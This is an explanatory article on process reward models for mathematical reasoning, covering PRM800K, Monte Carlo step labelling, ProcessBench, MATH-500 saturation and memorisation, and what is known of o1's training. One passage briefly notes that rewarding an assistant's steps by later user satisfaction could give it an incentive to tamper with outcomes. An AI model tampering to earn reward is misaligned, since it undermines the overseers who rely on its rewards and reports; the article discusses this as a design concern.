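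Even in mathematics, a right answer is a weaker sign of sound reasoning when the problem is harder. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to find the first error in solutions from twelve openly available models. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on the MATH competition problems, and 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. The experts counted missing justifications as errors, so these figures include incomplete arguments as well as false ones.

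More recent models make such errors too, but many of the errors are harmless. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues examined solutions to hard physics questions by leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error, but only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. The others were in side remarks, in reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, or in calculations where the error didn't affect the result. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found a similar pattern on a competition mathematics test. A panel of AI judges identified about one defect per solution with a right answer, but only one fatal defect for every six such solutions.

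One of the two serious errors in the physics study concerned a violin. The question was whether adding a mute to the bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model answered "down" and explained that the vibration's amplitude would fall. The answer was correct, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass, not because the amplitude does.

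## What did OpenAI's 2023 study and the PRM800K dataset show?

DeepMind trained its PRM on fewer than 10,000 step labels, too few to show how well the method could work with many more. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with about 800,000 human step labels, a stronger model and harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. This time the PRM picked out correct solutions clearly more often than the ORM did. OpenAI published the labels as PRM800K, and several of the researchers later worked on o1.

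The large models in the study all started from GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To make a generator, they had the model solve MATH problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those for a single pass, solely to teach it to write one step per line.

### How OpenAI built PRM800K

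Labellers read the generator's solutions line by line and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Positive steps were correct and reasonable, while negative steps were incorrect or unreasonable. The neutral label covered ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that was still technically valid, so that the researchers could decide later whether to count them as good or bad.

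One problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The generator's solution began by defining the goal as the largest number that divides both, then proposed splitting both into prime factors. The labeller marked both steps neutral. The first, for instance, had no mistake but made no progress. The third step gave 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000. The labeller marked it negative, rated four alternative versions of the same step, and moved on to another solution after about four and a half minutes. The generator had gone on to give 320,000 as its answer, which is too large to divide 200,000. The correct answer is 40,000.

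Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling each solution at its first mistake for two reasons. This made the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner, because the only extra information in the step labels was the location of that mistake. It also kept labeling costs down. Without an answer key, a person has to check a solution for mistakes to judge whether it is correct, so marking the first one takes little extra work. In fields without answer keys, process labels may therefore cost about as much as outcome labels.

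The labelling had two phases. In the first, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and Lightman and colleagues found many alternatives repetitive. The first phase supplied only about 5% of the final dataset.

In the second phase, which had ten rounds, the generator produced complete solutions in advance. Between rounds, the researchers retrained their PRM on the labels collected so far and used it to score a fresh batch of solutions. They then gave the labellers the solutions that had high scores but wrong final answers, which they called "convincing wrong-answer solutions". Each one contained at least one mistake that the current PRM had missed, so labelling it was likely to improve the PRM much more than labelling a solution with a glaring error. Because of this selection, most of the solutions in PRM800K are wrong, although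 many of their individual steps are right.

The researchers also checked the labellers. Before the second phase, each candidate labelled 30 solutions that the researchers had already marked, and had to agree with them at least 75% of the time. The researchers included more of these test solutions during the work and dropped labellers whose quality fell too far. In all, the researchers collected about 1.09 million labels. After removing the test solutions and those that labellers couldn't finish, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

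In his July 2023 talk, Lightman said that most of the labelling resembled a teaching assistant's work, and that OpenAI found PhD students in mathematics and physics who would do it for slightly more than a teaching assistant's pay. He saw two limits on the method. Ten times as many human labels cost about ten times as much, and harder problems need people with rarer skills, because someone who can't follow an olympiad solution can't label it. But labellers can judge the steps of a proof, which has no final answer for a program to check.

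### From step scores to a solution score

OpenAI's PRM reads a solution once and predicts a label at the end of each step. Suppose it gives a step a 70% chance of being positive, 25% of being neutral and 5% of being negative. The step scores 0.95 if neutral counts as good and 0.70 if it counts as bad.

To combine the step scores, the researchers tried both multiplying them and taking the lowest. The two rules can disagree, as with these two made-up solutions:

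| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The product ranks A, which has one doubtful step, above B, which has four slightly doubtful ones. The minimum ranks B higher because it depends only on the weakest step, so B's slight doubts don't accumulate.

Multiplying may look as if it assumes that mistakes are independent of one another, but it doesn't have to. By the rules of probability,

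P(all n steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct | step 1 correct) × … × P(step n correct | steps 1 to n − 1 correct).

Each factor in the formula is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM learned almost entirely from steps with no earlier mistakes, and its scores estimate these factors.

Lightman and colleagues tried both rules with both treatments of neutral steps, and all four versions performed within about one percentage point of each other. The best version multiplied the scores and counted neutral steps as good.

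### The main result

For each of 500 test problems, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions. Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one of them:

| Method | Problems solved | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 348 |

The ORM solved only 14 more problems than majority voting, and the PRM solved 29 more than the ORM. The PRM was ahead however many solutions were sampled per problem, and its lead grew as that number rose. Since a larger batch contains more wrong solutions that look correct, the growing lead suggests that the PRM was better at rejecting them. On the easiest problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from.

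Lightman said that if 99 of 100 solutions to a long trigonometry problem contained an algebra slip, the PRM could often find the one that didn't. Giving the generator a calculator hadn't raised the score above 78%, and he thought this was because the PRM was already throwing out most of the arithmetic mistakes.

The OpenAI researchers graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they didn't have people check how many of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty steps. A PRM trained to spot bad steps would probably choose solutions with fewer of them, but the 78.2% figure doesn't measure that.

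### A comparison on equal data

The 78.2% and 72.4% aren't directly comparable, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledged, because the two models had different training data. The researchers trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about 1.2 million in total, none of which were in PRM800K. They trained the PRM on 75,000 solutions chosen because they were hard to judge. Training the ORM on PRM800K instead would have caused a different problem, because nearly all of its labels would have been "incorrect". The researchers tried adding random solutions to balance the set, but the ORM did no better than when they trained it on the random solutions alone.

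False positives, solutions that the answer key marks as correct despite errors in their reasoning, also hurt the ORM's performance. They could have done so for a reason that has little to do with whether a label describes a step or a whole solution.

To separate these effects, the researchers needed many more labels than they could afford to buy from people. They therefore used the finished large PRM as a labeller for much smaller models, which had taken about 200 times less computation to pretrain. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and three kinds of small reward model learned from exactly the same solutions:

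1. A PRM learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step.
2. An ORM learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which was "correct" only if the reasoning held up throughout.
3. Another ORM learned from the answer key.

An algebra solution that halves 4 when it should take the square root still gets 2, so grading it against the answer key marks it correct. If a large PRM detects the mistake, the model trained on whole-solution labels receives the label "incorrect", and the model trained on step labels receives a label that places the mistake in step 3.

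The small PRM beat both ORMs at every amount of data. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM also did noticeably better than the one trained on labels from the answer key. So false positives explain part of the original gap, and feedback that locates the mistake explains at least some of the rest.

The right ORM to compare with depends on the question being asked. Lightman and colleagues preferred the second because they thought false positives were unusually common in MATH and wanted a result that would apply to other fields. But a developer with only an answer key would get the third. The second model's labels must come from a judge that can already check reasoning, and a developer who has such a judge could use its step labels instead.

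One weakness of the experiment is that its labels came from a model far more capable than the models learning from them. That model had its own blind spots, and it may also have been more consistent than a group of people, which would make its labels easier to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that a step label carries more information than an outcome label on the same solution, but it doesn't show that human step labels are worth their price. Lightman said in his talk that the part of the gap not due to false positives might be closed with a lot more outcome data. That is a serious possibility because outcome labels cost almost nothing where there is an answer key.

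### Why DeepMind found no difference

The small-scale experiment also helps explain why Uesato and colleagues had found no clear advantage for step labels. Compared with theirs, OpenAI's study used a more capable model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Lightman and colleagues thought the number of labels was the main reason the results differed. In their small-scale results, a PRM trained on a few solutions performed about as well as an ORM trained on many, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind had made. When OpenAI trained both kinds of model on the same number of solutions, the PRM performed better.

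OpenAI's researchers considered model capability a less important difference, because their small models benefited from step labels too. The harder problems may have mattered more than they acknowledged. Experts annotating ProcessBench later found mistakes in solutions with correct answers far more often on MATH than on GSM8K, the test DeepMind had used. Outcome labels are therefore less reliable on MATH, which would put an ORM at a disadvantage there regardless of how many step labels the PRM was trained on. Neither study varied only the difficulty of the problems, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

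### How much did active learning help?

OpenAI sent labellers the most convincing wrong solutions, a form of active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples people label. OpenAI could afford to build PRM800K only once, so it had no second dataset of randomly chosen solutions to compare it with. Lightman said in his talk that the researchers hoped this selection would get more value from each label but didn't know whether it had.

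They later tested the idea on the small models. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem and had it score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were those with wrong answers that the selector rated highest. The other 20% were the highest-rated remaining solutions, whether right or wrong, so that the set wouldn't consist almost entirely of failures. The large PRM again supplied the labels.

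Lightman and colleagues estimated from the slopes of the two trend lines that active learning made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. A reward model trained on 100 well-chosen solutions per problem should do about as well as one trained on 260 random ones. If the same ratio held for the human labels, which nobody tested, OpenAI would have needed about 2 million randomly chosen labels to match PRM800K.

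The gain shrank at the largest size. The researchers suggested this was because they were taking 200 of the 1,000 available solutions, which left less room to be selective. They also tried retraining the selector as new labels came in, as they had when collecting PRM800K. This was unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting reward models were no better. The 2.6-fold figure is therefore evidence for choosing convincing wrong answers, but not for repeatedly retraining the selector.

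### Fresh exam questions

GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text from the internet, where people discuss MATH problems, so it might have seen some of the test problems. Lightman and colleagues tried to filter MATH problems out of their extra mathematical training text, but they couldn't rule out reworded copies. They expected any such leak to help all three methods about equally.

As a further check, they used questions from recent American exams that had come out after GPT-4's training data was collected. Some came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which high-school students take for university credit, and others from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. For each question, each method chose from 100 solutions:

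| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including physics and chemistry, which aren't part of the MATH dataset. The ORM scored lower than majority voting, which uses no reward model, on all three AP exams. In calculus, the ORM got about 31 questions right, compared with 36 for majority voting and 39 for the PRM.

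One possible explanation is that the ORM had learned cues that go with right answers in competition mathematics but are less useful elsewhere, while checking a line of algebra is similar in any subject. The results fit this explanation, since the ORM beat voting by 16 percentage points on the AMC questions, which are most like those in MATH. But the researchers didn't test it, and the samples are small. In physics, the ORM trailed voting by only two questions.

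### The announcement's claim

On OpenAI's website, Lightman and others presented the study as evidence of a negative alignment tax in mathematics. They wrote that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. That fairly describes reinforcement learning with step rewards, but the study did not include any and used the step labels only to train reward models.

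Lightman and colleagues wrote that "process supervision" in their paper meant supervision of the reward model. They deliberately did not use it to train the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, though they called that a natural next step. If anything, the generator had received a little outcome supervision, because its formatting examples were solutions that had reached the right answer.

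In his talk, Lightman called it an open question how to use the labels to train models that write better solutions. He also pointed out the puzzle that GPT-4 still wrote wrong steps even though a version of it could learn to recognise them, and so must have contained some information about what makes them wrong. But he also said that supervising each step gave better performance than "end-to-end optimization", which usually means training the model itself on results, something the study also hadn't tried.

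### The 500 test problems become MATH-500

MATH originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues worried that their reward models would overfit to 7,500 problems, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for testing. Anyone who later trained on PRM800K had to use the same 500 to avoid testing on problems from the training set, and these 500 became a standard benchmark called MATH-500.

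OpenAI adopted it too. Its evaluation library, *simple-evals*, used MATH-500 in place of the original test for o1 and every later model. The scores rose quickly:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% |
| o1 | 96.4% |
| o3, high setting | 98.1% |
| o4-mini, high setting | 98.2% |

Before o1, models were already catching up with the 2023 result with a fraction of the computation. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, scored 76.6% on MATH in the same library. In 2023, OpenAI had needed a PRM and up to 1,860 solutions per problem to reach 78.2%.

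By 2025 the best models were solving almost every problem. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, an independent ranking, gives GPT-5 99.4%, equivalent to three wrong answers in 500. Vals AI's *MATH 500* uses the answer-checking program that OpenAI released with PRM800K, but it draws its own 500 problems from MATH, so its scores aren't directly comparable. By January 2026 its best score was 96.4%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because the benchmark was saturated.

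A step label would catch some of the mistakes that Vals AI recorded. In one problem, a model correctly reduced a trigonometric sum to 3 plus three other terms, which it calculated as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then added those three terms up to 8 instead of 9, so its final answer was 11 instead of 12.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divided it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio R. Their index is

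exp(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the uncertainty swamps the gap. On MATH-500 the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gave an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. The exact figure depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, which treats MATH-500 as if it had only about 22. With all 500, the index would be about 0.14, in their "low" band. But the gap between first and fifth place would still be only five problems, too few to show by the usual statistical standard that one model is better than the other.

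MATH-500 can still separate weaker models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, scored only 44.4% on Vals AI's version of the test. Liquid AI was still using it in 2026 to test compressed models, with five attempts at each problem.

Some smaller models have memorised the problems, though. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without having seen the whole question. The figures for a similar-sized Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly.

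Much research on rewards measures progress by training Qwen models and testing them on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on MATH-500 even when its rewards are random. They then trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. On those problems, only correct rewards reliably improved its performance.

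## How were human step labels replaced by automatic ones?

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), by a group at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a way to label reasoning steps without human readers. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct final answer. The group estimated that potential by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and checking the results against an answer key. This method, estimating a probability by random sampling, is called Monte Carlo estimation.

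### Labelling a step by what follows it

Monte Carlo labelling needs a problem with a known answer and a solution written by a model. It then works like this:

1. Cut the solution off after step t.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", continue from there N times, each time to a final answer.
3. Count how many of the N answers match the answer key.
4. Give step t a hard label of 1 if at least one answer matches and 0 if none does, or a soft label equal to the share that match.
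5. Repeat for the next step.

One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model started from the fact that the cosine repeats every 360°, and in step 2 it correctly reduced cos 568° to cos 208°. In step 3 it used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which led to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

Suppose a completer continues eight times from the end of step 2, and five of the continuations reach 152. Step 2 gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 5/8. If all eight continuations from the end of step 3 end in 28, step 3 gets a hard label and a soft label of 0.

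Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They trained PRMs on the hard labels and used the PRMs to choose among 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the solutions, the PRM's choices were correct on 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. Reinforcement learning with the step scores as rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an ORM raised it to 31.3%.

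To check the labels themselves, Wang and colleagues judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time. With more completions the agreement fell, because a single lucky completion is enough for a hard label of 1. If a completer recovers from a certain wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds is

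1 − 0.95^N,

which is 19% for four completions, 34% for eight and 96% for 64. The soft label doesn't have this problem, since it settles near 0.05. Wang and colleagues did find that soft labels came closer to human judgement as N grew, but PRMs trained on the two kinds performed about equally well.

### Finding the first error faster

Completing a solution from every step takes a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,040 hours of A100 chip time to label roughly a million steps with eight completions each, which would take a single chip more than two and a half years.

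*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that reduces the rounds of completions needed to label a solution. A PRM needs labels only up to the first error, so OmegaPRM looks for that error by binary search. In the paper's example, a quarter of the completions from the end of step 4 succeed, as do half of those from step 6, so the error must come after step 6. None from step 7 succeed, so step 7 is the first error. For an eight-step solution, this takes three rounds of completions instead of eight.

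OmegaPRM also keeps every completion. A completion that ends in a wrong answer gives a solution with an error somewhere, so the program can search it next. It gives priority to wrong completions that start from a point where most others succeed, much as OpenAI had sent its labellers convincing wrong answers. Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 when they used the same amount of computation to run completions from every step. They aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces, for which binary search alone would cut the computation only about fourfold, so most of the 75-fold gain presumably came from reusing completions.

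They trained their PRM on 1.5 million of the labels and used it to weight the votes among 64 solutions to each problem. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved, with two of Google's models as generators.

| How the system chose an answer | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 51 | 42.3 |
| Majority vote | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Vote weighted by a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 67.2 | 57.4 |
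| Vote weighted by a PRM trained on PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Vote weighted by OmegaPRM's PRM | 69.4 | 58.2 |

Luo and colleagues highlighted a rise in Gemini Pro's accuracy from 51% to 69.4%, but most of that gain came from ordinary majority voting. Using their PRM added 2.2 percentage points over voting alone, or 11 problems out of 500. The PRM still did better than one trained on human labels, without requiring people to judge any steps.

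People still had to supply the problems and their answers, so the method doesn't work for essays or open-ended research. *MM-PRM* (2025) extended it to problems with images, applying OmegaPRM's procedure to 10,000 of them from school mathematics and obtaining more than 700,000 step labels.

### What the new labels mean

A human label in PRM800K means that someone read the step and judged it sound, whereas a Monte Carlo label means that a particular model tends to reach the right answer when it continues from that step. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels therefore predicts future success, which makes it a value model in reinforcement learning terms. The running score of an ORM estimates the same quantity, but Monte Carlo labelling measures it more precisely because it uses eight endings for each step instead of one.

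Human and automatic labels can disagree in both directions. In the algebra problem with 3x² + 5 = 17, the model halves 4 when it should take the square root, and gets x = 2. Because this value is correct, every completion from that point gives the right answer, and the automatic method gives the wrong step a perfect label.

Wrong steps can also get good labels when the completer corrects the mistake. In the cosine problem, a completer might test the false identity on an easy angle, go back and reach 152. One such completion out of eight is enough for a hard label of 1. The problem grows as completers improve at correcting themselves. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats self-correction as a major source of false labels and lowers the scores of steps whose completions involved it.

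A correct step can be marked as an error when the completer isn't good enough to finish the solution. Suppose the first step of an olympiad solution is correct, but the completer succeeds from there only 10% of the time. There is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight completions fail and the step is marked as an error. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the label measures the completer's ability to finish from that step, so a different completer could give the same step a different label.

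Automatic labelling also affects the safety argument for process supervision. A Monte Carlo label depends entirely on what comes after the step, so it fails Farquhar and colleagues' requirement that the judge not see the result. This matters little in mathematics, where a model can't influence the answer key, but labelling an assistant's actions by users' later satisfaction would bring back the incentive to tamper.

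### Testing the labels against experts

Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both did better than PRM800K when measured by the number of correct final answers. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the mistakes in 3,400 solutions marked by experts. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had three people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics judge each candidate solution, and added up to two more until three agreed. They dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed.

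They dropped about 30% of the solutions this way, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The experts often disagreed even when they had reference solutions. Among the faulty olympiad-level solutions from Omni-MATH that they kept, the first three experts had agreed on the error's location less than half the time.

The ProcessBench score combines a, the percentage of faulty solutions in which a model finds the first error, with b, the percentage of sound solutions that it passes as sound:

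F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 gives a low score to a model that approves nearly everything. One PRM passed 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4.0% of the errors. The plain average of those two figures is 49.5, but the model's F1 is 7.7.

Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 on average, and the best of the other open PRMs scored 42.1. Zheng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM800K, and it scored 56.5. PRM800K's human labels came only from MATH problems, yet their advantage was largest on olympiad problems. Among general language models asked to look for errors, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, a small version of OpenAI's o1, scored 87.9.

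These PRMs had different underlying models, so the labels alone don't explain the differences in their scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Two of the sets contained the same solutions, but one had Monte Carlo labels and the other had labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged each step. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and had it choose the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven other tests.

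| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors, even though its training set was less than a third the size of each of the Qwen team's own sets. But on best-of-8, the order of the last three rows reverses, and none of the four PRMs matched majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

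Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how best-of-N scores solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Only the final answer counts, so a good PRM may lose a correct answer by marking such a solution down, while a PRM that misses the fault gets full credit. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. On average across the four difficulty levels, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. The earlier results in which automatic labels beat human ones are therefore weak evidence that the automatic labels were better judgements of reasoning. Another possible reason for those results is that the solutions in PRM800K, which came from a version of GPT-4, were a poor match for the Llama and Gemini solutions that the PRMs had to judge.

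The scores of existing PRMs showed the same drift towards judging outcomes. In four of the open PRMs, more than 40% of solutions got their lowest step score on the last step, which usually contains the answer. Multiplying step scores also doesn't make sense for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each score already predicts the final result, so the product counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for these PRMs, which amounts to using them as ORMs.

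To fix this, they kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A larger set filtered the same way produced PRMs that scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, far above the PRM trained on human labels. On best-of-8, however, the larger PRM got 69.3%, close to the 68.9% of an ORM of the same size.

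It is less clear what to do with steps from which only one or two completions succeed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that they behave like wrong steps mislabelled as correct. But when Zhang and colleagues required more successes for a positive label, their PRMs got worse. Both can be true if some of these steps are errors from which the model recovered by luck and others are sound steps on hard problems, in which case neither label suits them all.

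### Rewarding progress

If an automatic label measures the chance of success, a step's own contribution should be how much it changes that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed to reward this change, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(step) = P(success after the step) − P(success before the step).

The difference matters when a search selects which partial solutions to continue. Suppose the latest step in one partial solution lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%, while the latest step in another raises its chance from 20% to 40%. A search that ranks them by chance of success keeps the first, even though its latest step did harm. Adding a bonus for progress makes it more likely that the search will keep the second.

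The reward's usefulness also depends on which model's chance of success it measures. In reinforcement learning, rewarding a step for raising the policy's own chance of success adds nothing, because the standard update already compares each step with the policy's expected result. Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress with a different model, the "prover". Progress is hard to measure with a very weak prover, which fails before and after almost every step, or with a very strong one, which succeeds either way, even if the step only restates the question.

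They built provers of different strengths by letting a model try K times and keeping a correct solution if there was one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 1, the measured progress is 0.10. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the progress is 0.25. With K = 32, it rises only from 0.966 to 0.999. K = 4 worked best in the experiments. The best prover could be weaker than the model it helped. A 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with a 27-billion-parameter one.

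Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Google's Gemma models. Searching with these rewards was at least 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, the rewards improved accuracy by about 7% over an ORM, and training reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth as much data. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2%. The results support measuring progress, but they come from models of modest size and one kind of problem.

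This approach moves furthest from the original purpose of judging steps. Setlur and colleagues use step rewards only to produce more right answers, and nothing in the rewards favours reasoning that a person would endorse. They argue that a step reward should not mainly measure whether the step is correct, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer.

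### Verifiers that explain their verdicts

Other researchers returned to judging whether a step is correct, but had the PRM write out its reasons first, which Zheng and colleagues describe in their survey of PRMs as thinking before judging. An ordinary PRM reads the cosine solution and immediately outputs a score for step 3. In the ProcessBench tests, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, tested the identity claimed in that step at 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2 and that of 150° is −√3/2, so the model concluded that the identity was false and named step 3 as the first error.

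To turn such a critique into a score, researchers have the model end with "Yes" or "No" and use the probability it assigns to "Yes". In *GenPRM* (2025), the verifier also writes a short program to check the step, runs it, and receives the output before giving a verdict.

Critiques also reduce the need for labels, since a language model can already do a good deal of mathematics and mainly has to learn how to check it. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a critique-writing PRM on as few as 8,000 step labels and found that it outperformed ordinary PRMs trained on far more. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained such verifiers without known answers, which Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both require. However, writing a critique takes much more computation than producing a single number.

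Verifiers can judge actions as well as lines of mathematics. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had an AI agent propose several actions at each step and used a language model to choose among them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 49.8% with one proposal per step to 54.3% with nine. On TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, it rose from 48.7% to 55.7%.

A label taken from a model's critique records a judgment of whether the step is sound, as a human label does. A person can read the model's reasons and dispute them, which isn't possible with only a score or a count of successful completions. But those reasons may not be what produced the verdict, and a PRM trained on another model's critiques can learn to miss the same errors.

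### A few step labels and many outcome labels

Human labels are better at locating errors, while outcome labels are nearly free. In 2026 Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combined them by treating a solution as something that can break and be repaired. After each step the solution is either valid or contains an unresolved error. The PRM estimates a break probability α, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability β, that it fixes a spoiled one. If g is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

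g(1 − α) + (1 − g)β.

Suppose a solution is 95% likely to be valid, and the next step contains a clear mistake. That step has a 0.9 chance of making a valid solution invalid (α) and no chance of making an invalid one valid (β), so the probability falls to 0.095. If the following step corrects the mistake and has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, the probability rises to about 0.81. A PRM that treats everything after the first error as worthless can't represent this recovery. PRM800K contains few examples of it, because its labellers stopped at the first mistake.

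The formula also lets outcome labels train the PRM on individual steps. A step label corrects the probability at that step, while an outcome label directly corrects only the last probability. Because the last probability depends on every α and β before it, the correction passes back through the whole solution. Gan and colleagues used a random 20% of PRM800K, mixed with three times as many solutions that had only an outcome label. A language model had already removed outcome-labeled solutions whose answer and reasoning seemed to disagree.

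They then removed each kind of label in turn. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics problems, except for ProcessBench, where it gives F1.

| Labels used | Best-of-N | Guided search | ProcessBench | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

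Adding the step labels made almost no difference in choosing among finished solutions, but it raised the score for finding errors by nearly ten points. That score is still below the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM, which was trained on many more step labels. In reinforcement learning, Gan and colleagues used the PRM only on problems where every sampled solution had failed, because the final answers gave no signal there. Training on final answers alone reached 63.0. Adding the PRM trained on both kinds of label improved that result, but a PRM trained on either kind alone made it worse.

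## What part did process supervision play in OpenAI's o1?

OpenAI has published very little about how it rewarded o1 during training. The public evidence suggests that it rewarded final answers, and none of it shows that it rewarded individual reasoning steps. But OpenAI used some kind of reward model to choose among o1's solutions, and several people who worked on PRM800K also worked on o1. OpenAI may also have used step scores to prepare o1's training data.

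### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 in the post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought". During this training, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

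OpenAI didn't describe the reward it used in o1's reinforcement learning, so readers of the post can't tell what earned a reward, who or what assigned it, or whether it came once at the end or after every step.

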